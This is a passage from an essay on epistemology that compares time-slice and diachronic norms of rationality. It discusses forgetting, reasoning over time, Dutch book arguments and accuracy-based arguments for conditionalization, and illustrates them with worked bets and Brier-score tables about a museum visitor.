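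The details matter here. If there is a moment when the man has the study in mind and is still as confident as before, he breaks a synchronic norm at that moment, and Hedden can say so. To isolate a diachronic fault, we have to suppose that he responds properly at first. Say that his credence in the deterrent effect is 0.90, and that the study's result is six times as likely if there is no such effect. His credence should then fall to

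0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 6) = 0.60

and it does. Overnight he loses both the study and his new doubts, and he wakes up with credence 0.90 again. At every moment his credence fits the evidence he can still draw on. On diachronic evidentialism, however, the study is still part of his evidence in the morning, and his credence ought to be 0.60.

This version is closer to ordinary forgetting, and the man is less obviously irrational. The difference seems to be whether he lost the study *because* it was unwelcome. He need not have done so on purpose. Carr considers the objection that only voluntary discarding is irrational, and replies that cognitive biases are also involuntary, yet they plainly make people's beliefs irrational.

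A time-slice theorist can try to locate the fault in the man's present state. Hedden mentions a version of his view on which failing to conditionalize on a particular occasion need not be irrational, although being disposed to fail would be. If the man tends to lose unwelcome evidence, he still has that tendency when he wakes up. In his book chapter *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility* (2015), Hedden similarly argues that we need no separate norms requiring people to look for more evidence or to look without bias, because synchronic norms imply that doing so is rational.

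But suppose the man has a brother with the same bad tendency who has never come across a study that threatened his opinions. Only the man has thrown evidence away. If he has gone wrong in a way that his brother has not, their shared disposition can't be the whole explanation. Hlobil argues similarly that acting on a disposition in reasoning takes time, so a norm against doing so is diachronic.

Carr's example therefore supports a norm against losing evidence in certain ways better than it supports a norm against losing evidence at all. The narrower norm would still refute the universal claim.

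### A new mind every minute

Another of Carr's examples resembles the woman with the brain implant but is more extreme. An agent's beliefs change almost completely every minute, at random. A minute ago she would have said she was from Orlando, now she would say Paris, and a minute from now she will say Guelph. At each instant her credences obey the laws of probability, fit her current experiences, and satisfy any other synchronic norms we choose to add, however strict. Time-slice theorists must then call her ideally rational, but Carr thinks she is clearly doing worse than someone whose beliefs are more stable.

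Hedden accepts something close to this consequence. He imagines an evil demon that gives you very different experiences from moment to moment and erases your memory of the changes. He thinks you should then have very different beliefs at each moment, and calls this "bizarre and unfortunate, but not, I think, irrational". If you noticed the fluctuations, you would have evidence that something was wrong, and you should probably dismiss them as noise.

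However, the demon changes your evidence, and your beliefs rightly change with it. In Carr's example, the agent's beliefs change at random, and whether her evidence changes too depends on what evidence is. If it consists of what she knows, it changes whenever her beliefs do. Carr replies that she may still have been irrational to stop believing things she knew. If her evidence is her present experience, she has very little, because a person can call up only so many memories in a moment, and they support only a few of her beliefs. On that account, nearly everyone would be irrational nearly all the time, which is the same objection that time-slice theorists raise against conditionalization. Diachronic evidentialists count everything she has ever learned as evidence. Since this hardly changes from one minute to the next, her beliefs shouldn't change much either.

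Even if the agent is worse off than other people, she may not be less rational. Ignorance also leaves people worse off, and we don't call it irrational. Carr replies that if the agent falls short of an epistemic ideal because of how her beliefs change over time, then there is a diachronic epistemic norm, whether or not we call it a norm of rationality. Carr also tentatively proposes that norms of rationality concern the agent's state and not her surroundings. They describe an ideal information gatherer who isn't omniscient and can reach the truth only through evidence. Such an agent may be ignorant of what she has had no chance to discover, but she doesn't lose what she has found out.

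Carr credits Schwarz with an analogy that supports this picture. Suppose we are building a robot to gather information in whatever environment it ends up in, and we can program it to obey diachronic evidentialism. It seems fairly obvious that we should, because the robot will then lose no information and end up with more.

The analogy shows that we would want the robot to have a good memory, but we would also want it to have good cameras, and people with poor eyesight are not irrational. The proposal about agents and surroundings doesn't distinguish memory from cameras, because both are equally part of the robot.

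There is also more than one way to build a robot that loses nothing. One robot might store all its evidence and recalculate its credences at each moment from a fixed starting prior. Another might store no evidence and update its old credences by conditionalization. If both begin with the same prior and their evidence only accumulates, they will always agree, as Hedden shows in defending a synchronic rule like the one the first robot uses. The first robot still needs its store to last. Hedden can treat this as a matter of good hardware, like the cameras, but for Carr it is part of what makes a thinker rational.

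### Doing the best one can

Some of the resistance to diachronic norms comes from the principle that "ought" implies "can". On this principle, nobody is required to use evidence she can no longer access, such as something she has forgotten. Carr denies that the principle holds for belief, and the man drugged into believing contradictions is a counterexample. In her view, epistemic rationality has nothing to do with blame or responsibility.

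Carr adds that the principle fits forgetting especially badly. No human could have credence 1 in every truth of mathematics, but someone who has forgotten what she ate for breakfast was once in the state that the norm requires and needed only to stay in it. She can't make herself remember, but people can't make themselves believe things just by trying either, which Carr illustrates by inviting readers to try believing that they are a goat. If "ought" implied that kind of control, hardly any norm on belief would survive. Carr also reports that Schwarz, in a 2012 talk, traced the rejection of diachronic norms to the idea that they can't guide action, and thought that this idea confuses practical questions with epistemic ones.

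Carr uses a comparison with traffic law to rank these norms, with full coherence at the top and coherence at each time as the fallback. Further rules would cover people who can't manage even that. A driver who never gets a ticket satisfies the rule about paying tickets without doing anything, and a perfectly coherent person satisfies the lower rules in the same way. On this view, rationality is relative to an agent's cognitive limitations, and ideal rationality is rationality for an agent with none. A forgetful person can be as rational as she is able to be and still fall short of the ideal.

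Hedden could accept much of this, because his main arguments do not rely on "ought implies can". His own standard is demanding: when jurors disagree despite having the same total evidence, he thinks at least one of them must fall short of ideal rationality, although none of them need be unreasonable by ordinary standards. So he can't object to diachronic norms merely because people cannot meet them. His objection is that the past is not part of your present perspective, and this would apply even to a being with unlimited powers. Carr's ranking explains why time-slice norms look right for forgetful creatures, but only someone who already thinks that losing evidence is a failure of rationality will rank coherence over time highest.

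### If beliefs are whatever explains behaviour

Carr also argues from interpretivism, a view in the philosophy of mind that she says is influential among formal epistemologists. It holds that your credences are whichever ones make the best sense of how you are disposed to behave. If your behaviour is best interpreted as showing credence 0.6 in rain, the same facts also give you credence 0.4 in no rain. Likewise, whatever makes it true that you believe something also makes it true that you don't believe the opposite. Even responding to evidence becomes automatic, because the facts that make it true that you have received a piece of evidence also make it true that your credence in it has gone up.

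It is then hard to see how anyone could be incoherent. A common answer is that minds are fragmented, so that people believe different things in different contexts. Suppose a woman tells anyone who asks that the museum is closed on Mondays, but sets out to visit it on a Monday. We can make sense of her by attributing one belief to her when she answers questions and another when she plans her day. Her beliefs are coherent within each context at each time. Carr concludes that synchronic coherence is either a norm that nobody can break or a rule for people who attribute beliefs to others. Any real incoherence shows up only over time. Opponents of diachronic norms must therefore reject interpretivism or accept that there are no substantive norms on belief.

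One might object that each fragment would also have to update by conditionalization, making that norm trivial too. Carr replies that fragments can still conflict with one another, and that this is true because of facts about fragments that appear at different times.

This argument is less convincing than the other two. Many philosophers reject interpretivism, and even those who accept it can question the claim about time. On Monday morning the woman is disposed both to say "closed" if asked and to catch the bus to the museum. She acts on these dispositions at different times but has both at once, so her present state already seems to contain the conflict.

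Hedden's synchronic norms require credences to be coherent and also to favour simpler and more explanatory hypotheses. Someone who always expects the future to be unlike the past can obey the laws of probability and still break the second requirement. An interpretivist might say that the best interpretation of a person would never attribute such expectations to her, but that is a much stronger claim than saying that everyone is coherent.

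### Forming a belief takes time

Carr challenges Synchronicity directly, since on diachronic evidentialism what you ought to believe this morning can depend on a study you no longer remember. Podgorski does not challenge Synchronicity, but proposes norms for processes such as forming, reconsidering and updating beliefs. He understands a process as a pattern of mental states over time in which earlier states cause later ones. He contrasts this with Barry Lam's view that norms apply to changes of belief themselves, whatever causes them.

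His first example depends on people taking a little time to respond to evidence. Your friend Minnie promises to come to your birthday party. She is a pathological liar who delights in breaking promises, so a promise from her is normally excellent evidence that she will stay away. But she is also superstitious and always keeps promises she makes on the thirteenth of the month, and today is the thirteenth. You know all this and begin to form a belief about whether she will come. At the exact moment you finish forming it, you forget the date.

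What you can still remember at that moment supports the belief that Minnie will stay away. On the synchronic picture, that is the belief you ought to have formed. But to form it, you would have had to ignore good evidence that she was coming while you still had that evidence. Podgorski finds this wrong, and even stranger if you know beforehand that you are about to forget. You would then be giving up a belief you have every reason to think true to match evidence you know is misleading. He concludes that the evidence you have while forming a belief makes it rational to form it.

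He admits that once you have forgotten the date you may have to stop believing that Minnie will come, so the practical difference is small. A time-slice theorist could say that you were right to begin forming the belief, given what you knew then, but that you no longer had good reason to hold it by the time you had formed it. According to *Rational Delay*, this delay in forming beliefs undermines both the usual synchronic norms, which leave no time for a response, and the most natural diachronic modifications of them.

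Podgorski's other example relies more on causation. In one world, a woman acquires some evidence and reasons well to a new belief. In a second world, two women each go through half of this process. One gets the evidence and begins the same reasoning, but lightning strikes her before the belief forms, and she forgets the evidence and stops. Elsewhere, lightning gives the other woman the evidence and puts her brain into the state of someone halfway through the reasoning, and she then forms the belief. Together, the two halves make up the same succession of mental states as in the woman who reasoned normally. Yet nobody in the second world has formed a belief *in response to* the evidence. Podgorski thinks this difference matters to rationality, and that we can't capture it by assessing each moment separately.

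In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden (2016) finds these cases unconvincing. But he allows that Podgorski's general challenge might be a reason to accept requirements on processes like reasoning, provided they are derivative. A pattern of reasoning would then be rational only insofar as it tends to help a person better satisfy the synchronic norms. He had conceded less in *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility*, where he described reasoning as a self-help tool for agents with limited minds and argued that a theory of ideal rationality need not include norms for it.

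Long multiplication is a tool of this kind. It is worth following only because it leads to right answers, and someone who could see every answer at a glance would have no use for it. But most people do need it, and a person who makes two mistakes that cancel out has still multiplied badly. Hedden can agree, since his derivative norms allow him to criticize how she multiplied, but he denies that the method matters for its own sake.

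### Two ways to the same conclusion

Hlobil's contrast between a valid inference and a fallacy tests this without any forgetting or lightning. We can fill in its logical form with the museum. A visitor believes three things:

- The lights are off.
- If the museum is open, the lights are on.
- If the museum is closed, the lights are off.

She then concludes that the museum is closed. She might reason that the lights would be on if it were open, but they are off, so it is closed. This is a valid inference called modus tollens. Or she might reason only that the lights would be off if the museum were closed, and they are off, so it must be closed. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because those premises allow the lights to be off for some other reason. She has the same beliefs before and after the inference in both cases, with no other belief state in between, so Hlobil places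 the fault in the step she takes.

A time-slice theorist will probably answer that the visitor ends up holding her belief on a different basis, and that this basis is a fact about her present state. Hedden treats proper basing as derivative of what a person ought to believe, and would explain it by her present dispositions. Others think that basing itself involves the past. *A historical theory of believing for reasons*, from Washington University in St. Louis, summarizes a talk defending the view that we should understand believing something for a reason through the act of coming to believe it in a particular way.

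Hlobil is willing to grant Hedden a synchronic account of basing and changes the example to get around it. In the new version, a demon gives a second visitor the same beliefs as the first, who reasons badly, and on the same bad basis, though the second has done no reasoning. Both now hold a badly based belief, but only the first has committed a fallacy, and Hlobil counts the first as less rational. The distinction is subtle, and a time-slice theorist may deny that the second visitor is more rational.

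Much then depends on whether norms on reasoning are derivative. Hlobil argues that the rules of deduction don't get their authority from their reliability. In a world where the converse of every true conditional was also true, affirming the consequent would never lead anyone from true beliefs to a false one, but it would still be a fallacy. Hedden has a possible answer, because his derivative norms favour reasoning that helps people satisfy synchronic norms, such as believing what their evidence supports. People in that world might have no evidence that converses are always true, and the fallacy would then often lead them to true beliefs that their evidence didn't support.

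Hlobil's example of conditional proof is harder to deal with. Someone supposes that the museum is open, infers from this that its café must be open too, and concludes that if the museum is open, so is the café. She seems able to become justified in believing the conditional *by* reasoning this way, and Hlobil takes this to show that the norms on the reasoning are more basic than the norms on the resulting belief. Hedden would presumably say that her evidence supported the conditional before she worked it out. This brings back the question of whether to explain good reasoning by what the evidence supports, or the other way round.

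Hlobil also imagines a brain implant that prevents you from reasoning and instead gives you beliefs that satisfy the synchronic norms as reliably as possible. He thinks you would lose the good of reasoning correctly, whatever else you gained. If reasoning is only a tool for satisfying those norms, it's not clear that you would lose anything epistemic. Hedden also argues that norms of rationality must hold for every possible thinker, whereas norms on reasoning depend on the psychology of particular creatures. Hlobil replies that good reasoning is good no matter who does it, although we may excuse a creature that can't manage it.

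Titelbaum defends diachronic norms, but his position is close to Hedden's later one. A person reasons to make her beliefs consistent or to bring them into line with her evidence, and these are synchronic aims. But reasoning takes time, and it fails if her beliefs disappear or change partway through. Titelbaum therefore explains the value of stable belief by the synchronic aims it serves. He still calls his account genuinely diachronic, because its norms assess how attitudes at different times are related and do not reduce to synchronic norms. He suggests that the ability to keep one's beliefs intact may be something like an "executive virtue". Even if a person can't help lacking it, we can still regard the loss of her beliefs as rationally unfortunate. His remaining disagreement with Hedden is largely about whether a norm that serves synchronic aims can count as diachronic in its own right.

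### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Historical theories of justification hold that the way you acquired a belief can affect whether it is justified, whereas on current time-slice theories only your mental states at the time you hold the belief matter. The best-known historical theory is reliabilism. According to a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman*, reliabilists think a belief's mental history determines whether it is justified, so beliefs formed by guesswork or wishful thinking are unjustified even when they fit the person's other beliefs. A defender of diachronic norms doesn't have to accept reliabilism. Carr points out that a process's reliability depends on the agent's environment, whereas her own norms depend only on facts about the agent, past and present.

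Historical theories apply most clearly to forgotten evidence. Suppose two people believe that the museum closes at five. One read it on the museum's notice board years ago and the other guessed, but both have forgotten the source of their belief, and neither has learned anything relevant since. *About Time (and Place and Memory)* explains that a historical theory can let a belief keep the status it got from evidence the believer has forgotten. The person who read the notice may then be justified and the person who guessed may not, even if nothing in their present states distinguishes them. A time-slice theorist has to treat them alike in that case. She might say that both are justified, because each seems to remember the closing time and knows that such memories are usually right.

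In *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology* (2016), Thomas Kelly examines Goldman's claim that no current time-slice theory can adequately explain how memory preserves beliefs. Kelly argues that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman fail in their attempt to explain this using only a person's present states. He also argues against time-slice theories using cases of reasoning that extend over time. Hlobil, who agrees with Kelly's general view, says that a similar argument in an unpublished paper by Kelly depends on a case in which someone forgets evidence. Hlobil prefers his own example because it doesn't depend on forgotten evidence.

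Some of Kelly's criticism concerns how to state the time-slice view. Kelly raised problems for formulations such as the claim that two people in the same present mental state must be equally justified. *Evidentialism, Time-Slice Mentalism, and Dreamless Asleep* offers a version intended to avoid some of these problems. It says that only present mental states can *make* a belief justified.

Long proofs are a difficult case for the time-slice view. Suppose two mathematicians spend an afternoon proving the same theorem, and by the end neither can recall the details of the early steps. Both seem to remember checking them. One did check them properly, but the other made a mistake in the second hour and reached the right intermediate result by luck. If their present mental states are the same, a time-slice theorist must say that they are equally justified in believing the theorem. She could distinguish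 them by counting knowledge as a mental state, as Williamson does, but then their present states would differ only because of what happened that afternoon. If she doesn't, she can still say that neither has more reason to go back and check. A historical theorist can agree, and hold that only the careful mathematician's belief is supported by a proof.

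## Do betting losses or inaccuracy show that updating is required?

The examples so far rely on our judgment of whether someone has gone wrong, and people with different theories tend to judge them differently. Two kinds of argument for conditionalization are meant to avoid this problem by showing that anyone who departs from the rule loses something she already cares about, either money or accuracy (the closeness of her credences to the truth).

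### Three bets and a flag

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever takes them all. David Lewis and Paul Teller showed how to build one, with bets offered at different times, against someone who doesn't conditionalize. Hedden gives a version with abstract propositions, which we can fill in with the museum example. Let E be the proposition that a flag is flying over the museum, and H the proposition that the museum is open. At breakfast, the visitor's credence in E is 0.5 and her credence in H given E is 0.75. But if she sees the flag, her credence in H will be 0.65, and a bookmaker knows this.

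At breakfast the bookmaker pays her one cent to take Bets 1 and 2. If she later sees the flag, he pays her another cent to take Bet 3.

| | Flag, open | Flag, closed | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, at breakfast | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet 2, at breakfast | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3, at the gate | −$35 | +$65 | no bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair to her when she takes it. At breakfast, Bet 1 is worth 0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75 = 0 to her if the flag is flying, and nothing if it isn't. Bet 2 is an even bet on something she thinks as likely as not. At the gate, Bet 3 is worth 0.65 × (−35) + 0.35 × 65 = 0. The extra cents make each offer slightly better than fair, so she accepts, and she ends the day about $5 poorer whatever happens.

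In effect, she agrees at breakfast to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the museum is open, and at the gate she sells an identical ticket for $65. That costs her $10 if the flag is flying and nothing otherwise. Bet 2 spreads the loss evenly over the two cases.

The bookmaker has to know in advance which way she will depart from conditionalization, because he would need the opposite bets if she were going to move to 0.85. The argument is therefore aimed at people who depart from the rule predictably. It doesn't obviously apply to someone who normally conditionalizes and lapses once without warning.

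It also assumes that whatever she becomes certain of is true. Suppose she and the bookmaker both mistake a bedsheet for the flag, and she takes Bet 3. If the museum is closed, she loses $5 on Bet 2 but wins $65 on Bet 3, for a net gain of $60. Pettigrew (2020) credits Michael Rescorla with pointing out that the standard arguments for conditionalization rely on this assumption, and with constructing a Dutch book that does not. Pettigrew generalizes Rescorla's result and extends one of the accuracy arguments in the same way.

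A more serious worry is that the argument would also support Reflection, which has clear counterexamples, such as the drinker who expects to overrate his driving. If E is the proposition that the visitor's later credence in H will be 0.65, the same three bets work against anyone who violates Reflection. Hedden reports that Christensen drew this lesson in 1991 and that R. A. Briggs has tried to defend the argument for conditionalization but not for Reflection. He also cites a rebuttal of Briggs by Anna Mahtani.

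### Two selves with one purse

Hedden's own objection is that the argument begs the question. He compares the visitor's situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The visitor at breakfast and the visitor at the gate are the two prisoners, and accepting a bet corresponds to betrayal.

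The calculations support Hedden. If the flag is flying, her breakfast credences make Bet 3 worth 0.75 × (−35) + 0.25 × 65 = −$10. Her credences at the gate make the two breakfast bets worth 0.65 × 25 − 0.35 × 75 + 5 = −$5. Each self wishes the other would refuse, each gains a cent by accepting, and both would prefer that neither had accepted. When this happens to two people, we don't conclude that either person or the pair is irrational. He thinks we should treat one person at two times the same way.

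Unlike ordinary prisoners, who don't care about each other, the visitor presumably cares about her later self. Hedden replies that the visitor's two selves lose money because they disagree about how to promote the interests they share. Suppose Ada and Ben are a couple with one bank account. They have read different guidebooks, and Ada's credence that the museum is open given that the flag is flying is 0.75, while Ben's is 0.65. If the bookmaker bets with Ada at breakfast and with Ben at the gate, he takes $5 from their account. They should have talked to each other, but the loss is no reason to think that either credence was unreasonable.

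Hedden's reply blocks the betting argument for diachronic norms, but it doesn't show that there are no such norms. It treats the visitor at two times as if she were two people, and a defender of the norms will say that this is the mistake. That objection doesn't rescue the betting argument, because Lewis and Teller's bets were supposed to persuade people who don't yet accept a diachronic norm. The bets do so only if a predictable loss shows irrationality in one person when the same loss shows none in a couple, and anyone who doubts the norm can doubt this too.

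The defender might add that Ben has evidence Ada lacks, whereas the visitor at the gate still has all the evidence she had at breakfast and has also seen the flag. Her change of opinion looks worse than a disagreement between the couple. Hedden can agree, because on his account at least one of her opinions doesn't fit the evidence she has when she holds it. That is a fault at a single moment, and the bets add nothing to the explanation of it.

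In a blog post defending time-slice rationality, DiGiovanni points out that an earlier self who foresees the loss can refuse an offer because of what she expects her later self to do, or can bind her later self in advance. Refusing helps the visitor only if it also prevents the later offer. If the bookmaker will be at the gate anyway, refusing Bets 1 and 2 merely costs her a cent, since by her breakfast credences she still expects to lose on Bet 3. If her refusal sends him home, she saves $5.

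If she only intends to refuse Bet 3, she hasn't bound herself to refuse it. DiGiovanni argues that such an intention doesn't oblige her later self to follow through, any more than endorsing a social rule obliges other people to follow it. At the gate she can choose only whether to take one more bet, not the whole sequence. A defender of diachronic norms would answer that a rational person shouldn't need protection from her own future opinions. But this again assumes that her opinions at different times must agree in a way that two people's opinions need not.

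Hedden also objects that losing money is a practical matter and gives no epistemic reason to conditionalize. He considers a version of the argument on which the bets only bring out an inconsistency between three requirements:

- At breakfast, she ought to accept Bets 1 and 2.
- At the gate, she ought to accept Bet 3.
- She ought not to accept all three.

She can't satisfy all of these if she sees the flag. Hedden rejects the third, because he thinks the rational "ought" applies to decisions at particular moments, not to sequences of actions that need later selves to cooperate. That is the time-slice view applied to action, so the argument without money still depends on the original disagreement.

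### The average of later predictions

The size of the loss in Hedden's example reflects only the size of the bets, since a bookmaker who doubled them would win twice as much. To measure how far someone's updating is out of line, we have to limit what she can stake. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, do this for machine-learning models, most of which do not update by exact conditionalization. Their test is the expected-future condition, which requires a current prediction to equal the average of the predictions one expects to make after updating. (Statisticians call this the martingale property.)

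Suppose the visitor's credence that the museum is open given that there is *no* flag is 0.4, and that she will adopt exactly this credence if she sees none. At breakfast her credence that the museum is open should then be

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575

but the credences she will actually have later average

0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.525

Let D be the total variation distance between the two predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a question with only two answers, this is just the difference between the two numbers, so D = 0.05. Reason and colleagues prove that the largest share of her wealth she can be sure to lose, under their rules for betting, is

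D / (1 + D) = 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 0.048

or about 4.8%. If she starts with $100, the bookmaker can take it in three trades, each at a price she thinks fair:

1. At breakfast he sells her a ticket that pays $95.24 if the museum is open. She pays $54.76, which is 0.575 of that amount.
2. He also buys a promise from her. Once she knows about the flag, she must pay him whatever she then thinks such a ticket is worth. She expects this to average $50, so she charges him $50.
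3. After she has looked for the flag, he buys an identical ticket from her at her new price.

She has $95.24 left after breakfast. She pays as much to keep her promise as she gets for the ticket in the third trade, and she later owes as much on that ticket as she collects on the first. She therefore finishes with $95.24, whether or not the museum is open. The bookmaker can't raise the stakes any further because the rules require her always to have enough money to cover the most she might owe on the contracts she has sold, without counting those she holds.

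The loss measures a mismatch among her own predictions, and Reason and colleagues note that it doesn't show either prediction to be inaccurate. Nor does the condition detect every failure to conditionalize. Suppose that, if there is no flag, the visitor will move to 0.5 instead of 0.4. Her later credences now average

0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.575

which matches her credence at breakfast. D is zero and the three trades win the bookmaker nothing, although she will now respond wrongly to both possible pieces of news. One error hides the other.

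Hedden's bets still cost her $5, because Bet 1 depends on the flag and the museum together, and none of the three trades does. She also violates the condition if we apply it to her credence that the flag is flying *and* the museum is open. That credence is 0.375 at breakfast, but later it will be 0.65 if she sees the flag and 0 if she doesn't, which averages 0.325. Assuming she becomes certain of what she sees, the condition would have to hold for every combination of this kind to guarantee that she conditionalizes. Reason and colleagues define it separately for each target, history and update. They regard this as a limitation but also as an advantage, since incoherence about questions nobody will ask may do no harm.

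A time-slice theorist can accept the expected-future condition as a requirement that the visitor's credences at breakfast fit how she is then disposed to update them. If they don't fit, she has that fault before she leaves the house.

### Scoring credences for accuracy

Accuracy arguments drop the bookmaker. To use them we need a way to measure how far credences are from the truth, and the best-known measure is the Brier score. For each proposition, take 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, subtract the credence, and square the result. The score is the sum over all the propositions we are interested in:

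score = (truth value − credence)² + (truth value − credence)² + …

A perfect score is 0, and higher scores are worse. A credence of 0.75 that the museum is open scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if it is open and (0 − 0.75)² = 0.5625 if it is closed.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper, so anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to score better than any particular alternative. Someone with credence 0.75 expects it to score 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875, and expects a credence of 0.65 to score 0.1975. The difference is the square of the gap between the two credences.

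Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, use scores of this kind to argue for conditionalization. Before the evidence comes in, a person compares plans, each of which specifies the credences she would adopt for every piece of evidence she might receive. A plan's score in a given situation is the score of the credences it would give her there, and its expected score is the average across situations, weighted by her present credences. Within the situations where she learns E, those weights are in the same proportions as her present credences given E, so by strict propriety those are the best credences to adopt there. The same holds for everything else she might learn, so conditionalizing has a better expected score than any other plan.

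Here are the visitor's plans, scored on whether the museum is open.

| Credence if flag / if no flag | Average later credence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.40 (conditionalizing) | 0.575 | 0.21375 |
| 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.21875 |
| 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.22375 |

The last plan passes the expected-future condition for this question because its errors cancel out in the average. The Brier score still counts those errors, so the plan has the worst expected score.

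Peter Brown gave a similar argument in 1976 about decisions of any kind. Whatever options a person will face after the evidence comes in, planning to conditionalize maximizes the value she expects from her choice. Like the Dutch book argument, Brown's gives practical reasons, but it doesn't depend on anyone trying to exploit her.

### Having a plan and following it

All of these expected scores use the visitor's credences at breakfast. At the gate her credence is 0.65, and by that credence she expects 0.65 to score 0.2275 and 0.75 to score 0.2375. If she cares only about accuracy, she has no reason at the gate to return to the 0.75 she planned at breakfast.

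Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, distinguish planning to conditionalize from actually doing it. The first is a synchronic norm, and Greaves and Wallace's argument supports it if people should minimize expected inaccuracy. The second is a diachronic norm and needs a further assumption. One candidate is a principle that Sarah Paul calls diachronic continence, which says it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing has happened that you failed to allow for when you made it. Another is that the visitor should still judge her options at the gate by her breakfast credences. But those credences don't take account of the flag, so it isn't clear why she should still use them. Pettigrew and Briggs call both assumptions controversial.

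Pettigrew and Briggs also want a stronger argument for the plan itself. A bad expected score makes a plan unwise, but people can take bad risks without being inconsistent. So they assess *strategies*, each of which combines a set of initial credences with a plan for updating. A strategy's score is the score of its initial credences plus the score of the credences its plan delivers. One strategy strongly dominates another if it scores better however things turn out. According to their theorem, every strategy that doesn't conditionalize is strongly dominated by some strategy that does, and no strategy dominates a conditionalizing strategy whose credences obey the laws of probability.

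We can check this for the visitor who plans to move to 0.65 if she sees the flag and 0.4 if she doesn't. The table compares her strategy with one that starts from slightly different credences at breakfast and conditionalizes them on the evidence, which gives 0.682 with the flag and 0.4 without. We score both strategies in each of the four possibilities, before and after the evidence.

| Possibility | Her breakfast credence | Her total score if true | Alternative breakfast credence | Alternative's total score if true |
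|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, open | 0.375 | 0.781 | 0.348 | 0.778 |
| Flag, closed | 0.125 | 1.881 | 0.162 | 1.879 |
| No flag, open | 0.200 | 1.606 | 0.196 | 1.600 |
| No flag, closed | 0.300 | 1.006 | 0.294 | 1.004 |

The alternative does better in every row. The margins are small, but she can know this at breakfast without knowing anything about the flag or the museum. Because the alternative changes both her breakfast credences and her plan, the comparison shows that her credences and plan don't fit together, but not which of them is wrong.

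In *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, Nielsen (2021) gives a counterexample to one claim in the general theorem. He concludes that Pettigrew and Briggs's argument is unsound as it stands and looks for a sound version. The visitor's case doesn't depend on the theorem, since we can check the four rows directly.

So far we have found a mismatch between two parts of her state at breakfast, when she has her strategy. This leaves open what dominance requires of her at the gate. Pettigrew and Briggs think the argument extends to her credences over time. They say that it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime, and that a person whose successive credences don't fit together could have been more accurate in total, whatever happened. They take this to support a wide-scope diachronic norm, which forbids only the mismatch between her credences at breakfast and at the gate. They admit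 that a sceptic could insist that only accuracy at a particular time matters, and they aren't sure how to settle the dispute.

Extending the accuracy argument from single times to a lifetime has the same weakness as the Dutch book argument. Ada and Ben's credences could also have a worse combined accuracy score than some other pair in every possible situation, and we wouldn't usually fault either of them for this. Adding up one person's scores over time matters only if we already think her accuracy at different times should be assessed together.

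One of Pettigrew and Briggs's own examples makes the difficulty worse. On Saturday morning someone buys cinema tickets for that evening. In the afternoon he changes his mind and sells them to a friend for slightly less than he paid. He would have been better off doing neither, but Pettigrew and Briggs say that changing your mind isn't irrational, and that the same is true of belief. They conclude that the argument doesn't support the narrow-scope norm, on which the earlier credences determine what the later ones should be. But if the pair of transactions is rational despite being dominated, it's hard to see why a dominated pair of credences should violate a wide-scope norm.

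### Good plans and good dispositions

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, questions even the synchronic half of the argument. We usually judge a plan by how well things will go if we carry it out. If you carry out a plan for what to believe on learning E, then E is true, you have learned E, and you have adopted the credence the plan recommends. When we judge such a plan, the last two facts sometimes matter as well as the first.

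Horowitz imagines buying a salamander that is either red or spotted. You know only that she has bought one, so a credence of 0.5 in each colour seems right. Now suppose she wants you to be correct and can somehow make her choice match your beliefs. She buys the red one if you are sure that it's red, and tosses a coin if your credence is 0.5. The plan to have credence 0.5 in red is then certain to score 0.25 on that proposition, while the plan to be sure that it's red is certain to score 0. Certainty is the more accurate plan, but it hardly seems a rational response to learning only that she has bought a salamander. The calculations about the museum avoided this problem because the visitor's credences don't affect whether it is open.

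Miriam Schoenfield has suggested judging plans by what happens when people *try* to carry them out. Suppose a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach Paris, then notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her judgement. Conditionalizing correctly on all her evidence would leave her confident about the fuel. But if she plans to conditionalize, she may well make a mistake she can't detect, so a safer plan is to suspend judgement about any calculation she does at that height. Horowitz points out that judging plans this way leads further from conditionalization.

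She recommends defending the *disposition* to conditionalize instead. Connie and Donnie both think a certain pet is very likely to be green, given that it's a lizard. On learning that it's a lizard, Connie is disposed to become confident that it's green, and Donnie that it's blue. Donnie's disposition leads to beliefs that are inaccurate by his own estimate, and we can criticize it without asking whether he would endorse it as a plan. We can also explain why Connie shouldn't use facts she hasn't learned, even if they would make her more accurate, because rationality is different from omniscience.

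This seems a better account of what is good about conditionalizing, but it doesn't show that an agent who has the disposition must follow through on it. Connie has her disposition now, so a time-slice theorist can approve of it. If it fails to operate once, the argument doesn't show that the resulting belief is irrational. Horowitz also observes that when it is time to carry out a plan, we may know less than we expected to, and it may then make sense to do something else.

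### Exchanging one answer for another

Accuracy can even favour breaking conditionalization. Christensen's belief-downloader raised this possibility, and *Don't Stop Believing* works out a case in detail. A coin is either fair or biased towards heads, with a 3/4 chance of landing heads if it's biased. You and a colleague start with the same credences:

| Possibility | Starting credence | Your credence after learning "heads" |
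|---|---|---|
| Fair, heads | 1/4 | 0.4 |
| Fair, tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| Biased, heads | 3/8 | 0.6 |
| Biased, tails | 1/8 | 0 |

You learn that the coin landed heads. Your colleague learns whether it is fair or biased, but you don't know which she learned. You can keep your credences or adopt hers, but you can't have both pieces of information.

We can score each option over the four possibilities. If you keep your credences, they will score 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 if the coin is fair and 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if it is biased. The expected score is

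0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48

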